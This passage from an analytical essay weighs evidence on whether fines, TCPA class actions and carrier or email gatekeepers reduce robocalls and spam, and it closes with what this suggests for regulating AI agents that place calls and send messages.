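The total is now more than seven years old, and a few later cases came closer to collecting the fine. In 2021 the FCC fined Scott Rhodes $9.9 million for thousands of robocalls with false caller IDs. The Justice Department sued, but a federal court did not order him to pay until 2024, and the order does not show that he has paid.

The FTC did better at collecting penalties because it gets its judgments from courts. IAPP's *FCC and FTC admit challenges to collecting penalties* reports that the FTC had won $1.5 billion in judgments in robocall and do-not-call cases since 2004 and collected $121 million of it, or 8%. Dish alone later paid the federal government slightly more than the amount collected.

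Agencies are more likely to pursue a company to the end if it has money, so the list of those who paid partly reflects whom the agencies chose and does not establish that solvent companies behave better. The numbers do show that a $200 million fine against a man with a rented server and no assets is mostly symbolic, because he cannot pay it.

### Whether private lawsuits deter the right callers

Private plaintiffs can sue without the Justice Department. They filed roughly 500 TCPA class actions in the first quarter of 2025, about twice as many as a year earlier. Their suits can also reach conduct that regulators have failed to stop, as the class action over calls by one of Dish's retailers did.

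The argument for these lawsuits is that a company with assets can't treat $500 a call as a cost of doing business. If the lawsuits deter such companies, the benefit is calls that businesses never make, which the available statistics can't measure.

Critics reply that the lawsuits punish the wrong people. The US Chamber of Commerce's legal institute counted 3,121 TCPA suits in the 17 months after the FCC broadened its reading of the law in 2015, 46% more than in the 17 months before. It complained that the suits targeted legitimate businesses in dozens of industries instead of scam callers. The Chamber represents the defendants, but it is right about the incentive, because a lawyer who works for a share of the damages will not sue someone who cannot be found or cannot pay.

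Some plaintiffs have also sought out violations. Melody Stoops of Pennsylvania bought at least 35 mobile phones and gave them Florida numbers, hoping to get calls meant for the numbers' previous owners who had fallen behind on their debts. In 2016 a federal judge threw out her case against Wells Fargo because the calls had not harmed any interest of hers that the law protects. Cases like hers support stricter rules about who can sue, but they don't show that most plaintiffs seek out violations.

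Individuals receive little compensation from the lawsuits. In 2014, Capital One and several debt collectors agreed to pay $75.5 million over automated calls to mobile phones. About 1.4 million of the roughly 17 million people covered filed a claim, and each claimant received $34.60.

In 2021, the Supreme Court narrowed the definition of an autodialer in Facebook v. Duguid, which created something like a natural experiment. TCPA filings fell sharply. If the threat of lawsuits had been preventing many robocalls, the total should have jumped, but YouMail's estimate stayed in its usual range. This is weak evidence against a large deterrent effect on the overall number of robocalls. However, the ruling left in place the ban on artificial voices without consent, and phone companies had to start signing calls at about the same time, which may have offset any increase.

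### What this suggests for AI agents

Rules and penalties probably influence organisations that regulators can find and that have something to lose. The retailers' opt-outs, the fall in Canadian spam and the money from Dish all support this, although none comes from a controlled comparison. The heating firm, for example, has an address, a bank account and customers who know its name, so a $500 claim for each unlawful call gives it a good reason to check its AI agent's suppression list. Scammers who run the same AI agent through rented accounts have no such reason, and they may well cause most of the harm.

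The evidence that gatekeepers matter more than fines is good for email and mixed for phone calls. One phone case supports the idea. In July 2022 the FCC ordered US phone companies to stop carrying calls from an operation behind billions of car warranty robocalls, and it later reported that such calls had fallen by 99%. The FCC fined the operation almost $300 million a year later, after the calls had stopped. But the total number of robocalls hardly changed, so the callers may have moved on to other scams.

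Signing has achieved much less than filters and blocking orders, perhaps because a signature only labels a message, while the other two stop it from arriving. Incentives probably matter too. Gmail loses users if their inboxes fill with spam, but a small phone company that signs robocalls earns money from the callers. If incentives do matter, a mail provider is likely to police AI agents more strictly than an AI calling service whose customers are the callers, unless the law holds the service responsible for their calls.

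Penalties and gatekeepers are less effective when sending is cheap. In 2008, University of California researchers secretly took over part of a spam network and found that about 350 million emails advertising a fake pharmacy led to 28 attempted purchases. When sending costs almost nothing, spam is still worth sending even if a filter stops 99% of it, and a spammer who loses an account can open another. AI agents lower the cost of writing a message for one person, which used to be expensive. This also makes spam harder to filter, because one of the easiest ways to recognise it is that thousands of people get the same text.

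Call statistics so far show no surge attributable to AI. YouMail's estimate of robocalls for July 2026 was about the same as for July 2025. But the number of calls may not reflect the harm they do. Altwlkany and colleagues cite FTC figures in which the median reported loss to phone fraud rose from $1,400 in 2022 to $1,835 in 2025, faster than inflation. More convincing calls could explain the increase, but so could a change in which victims report their losses.
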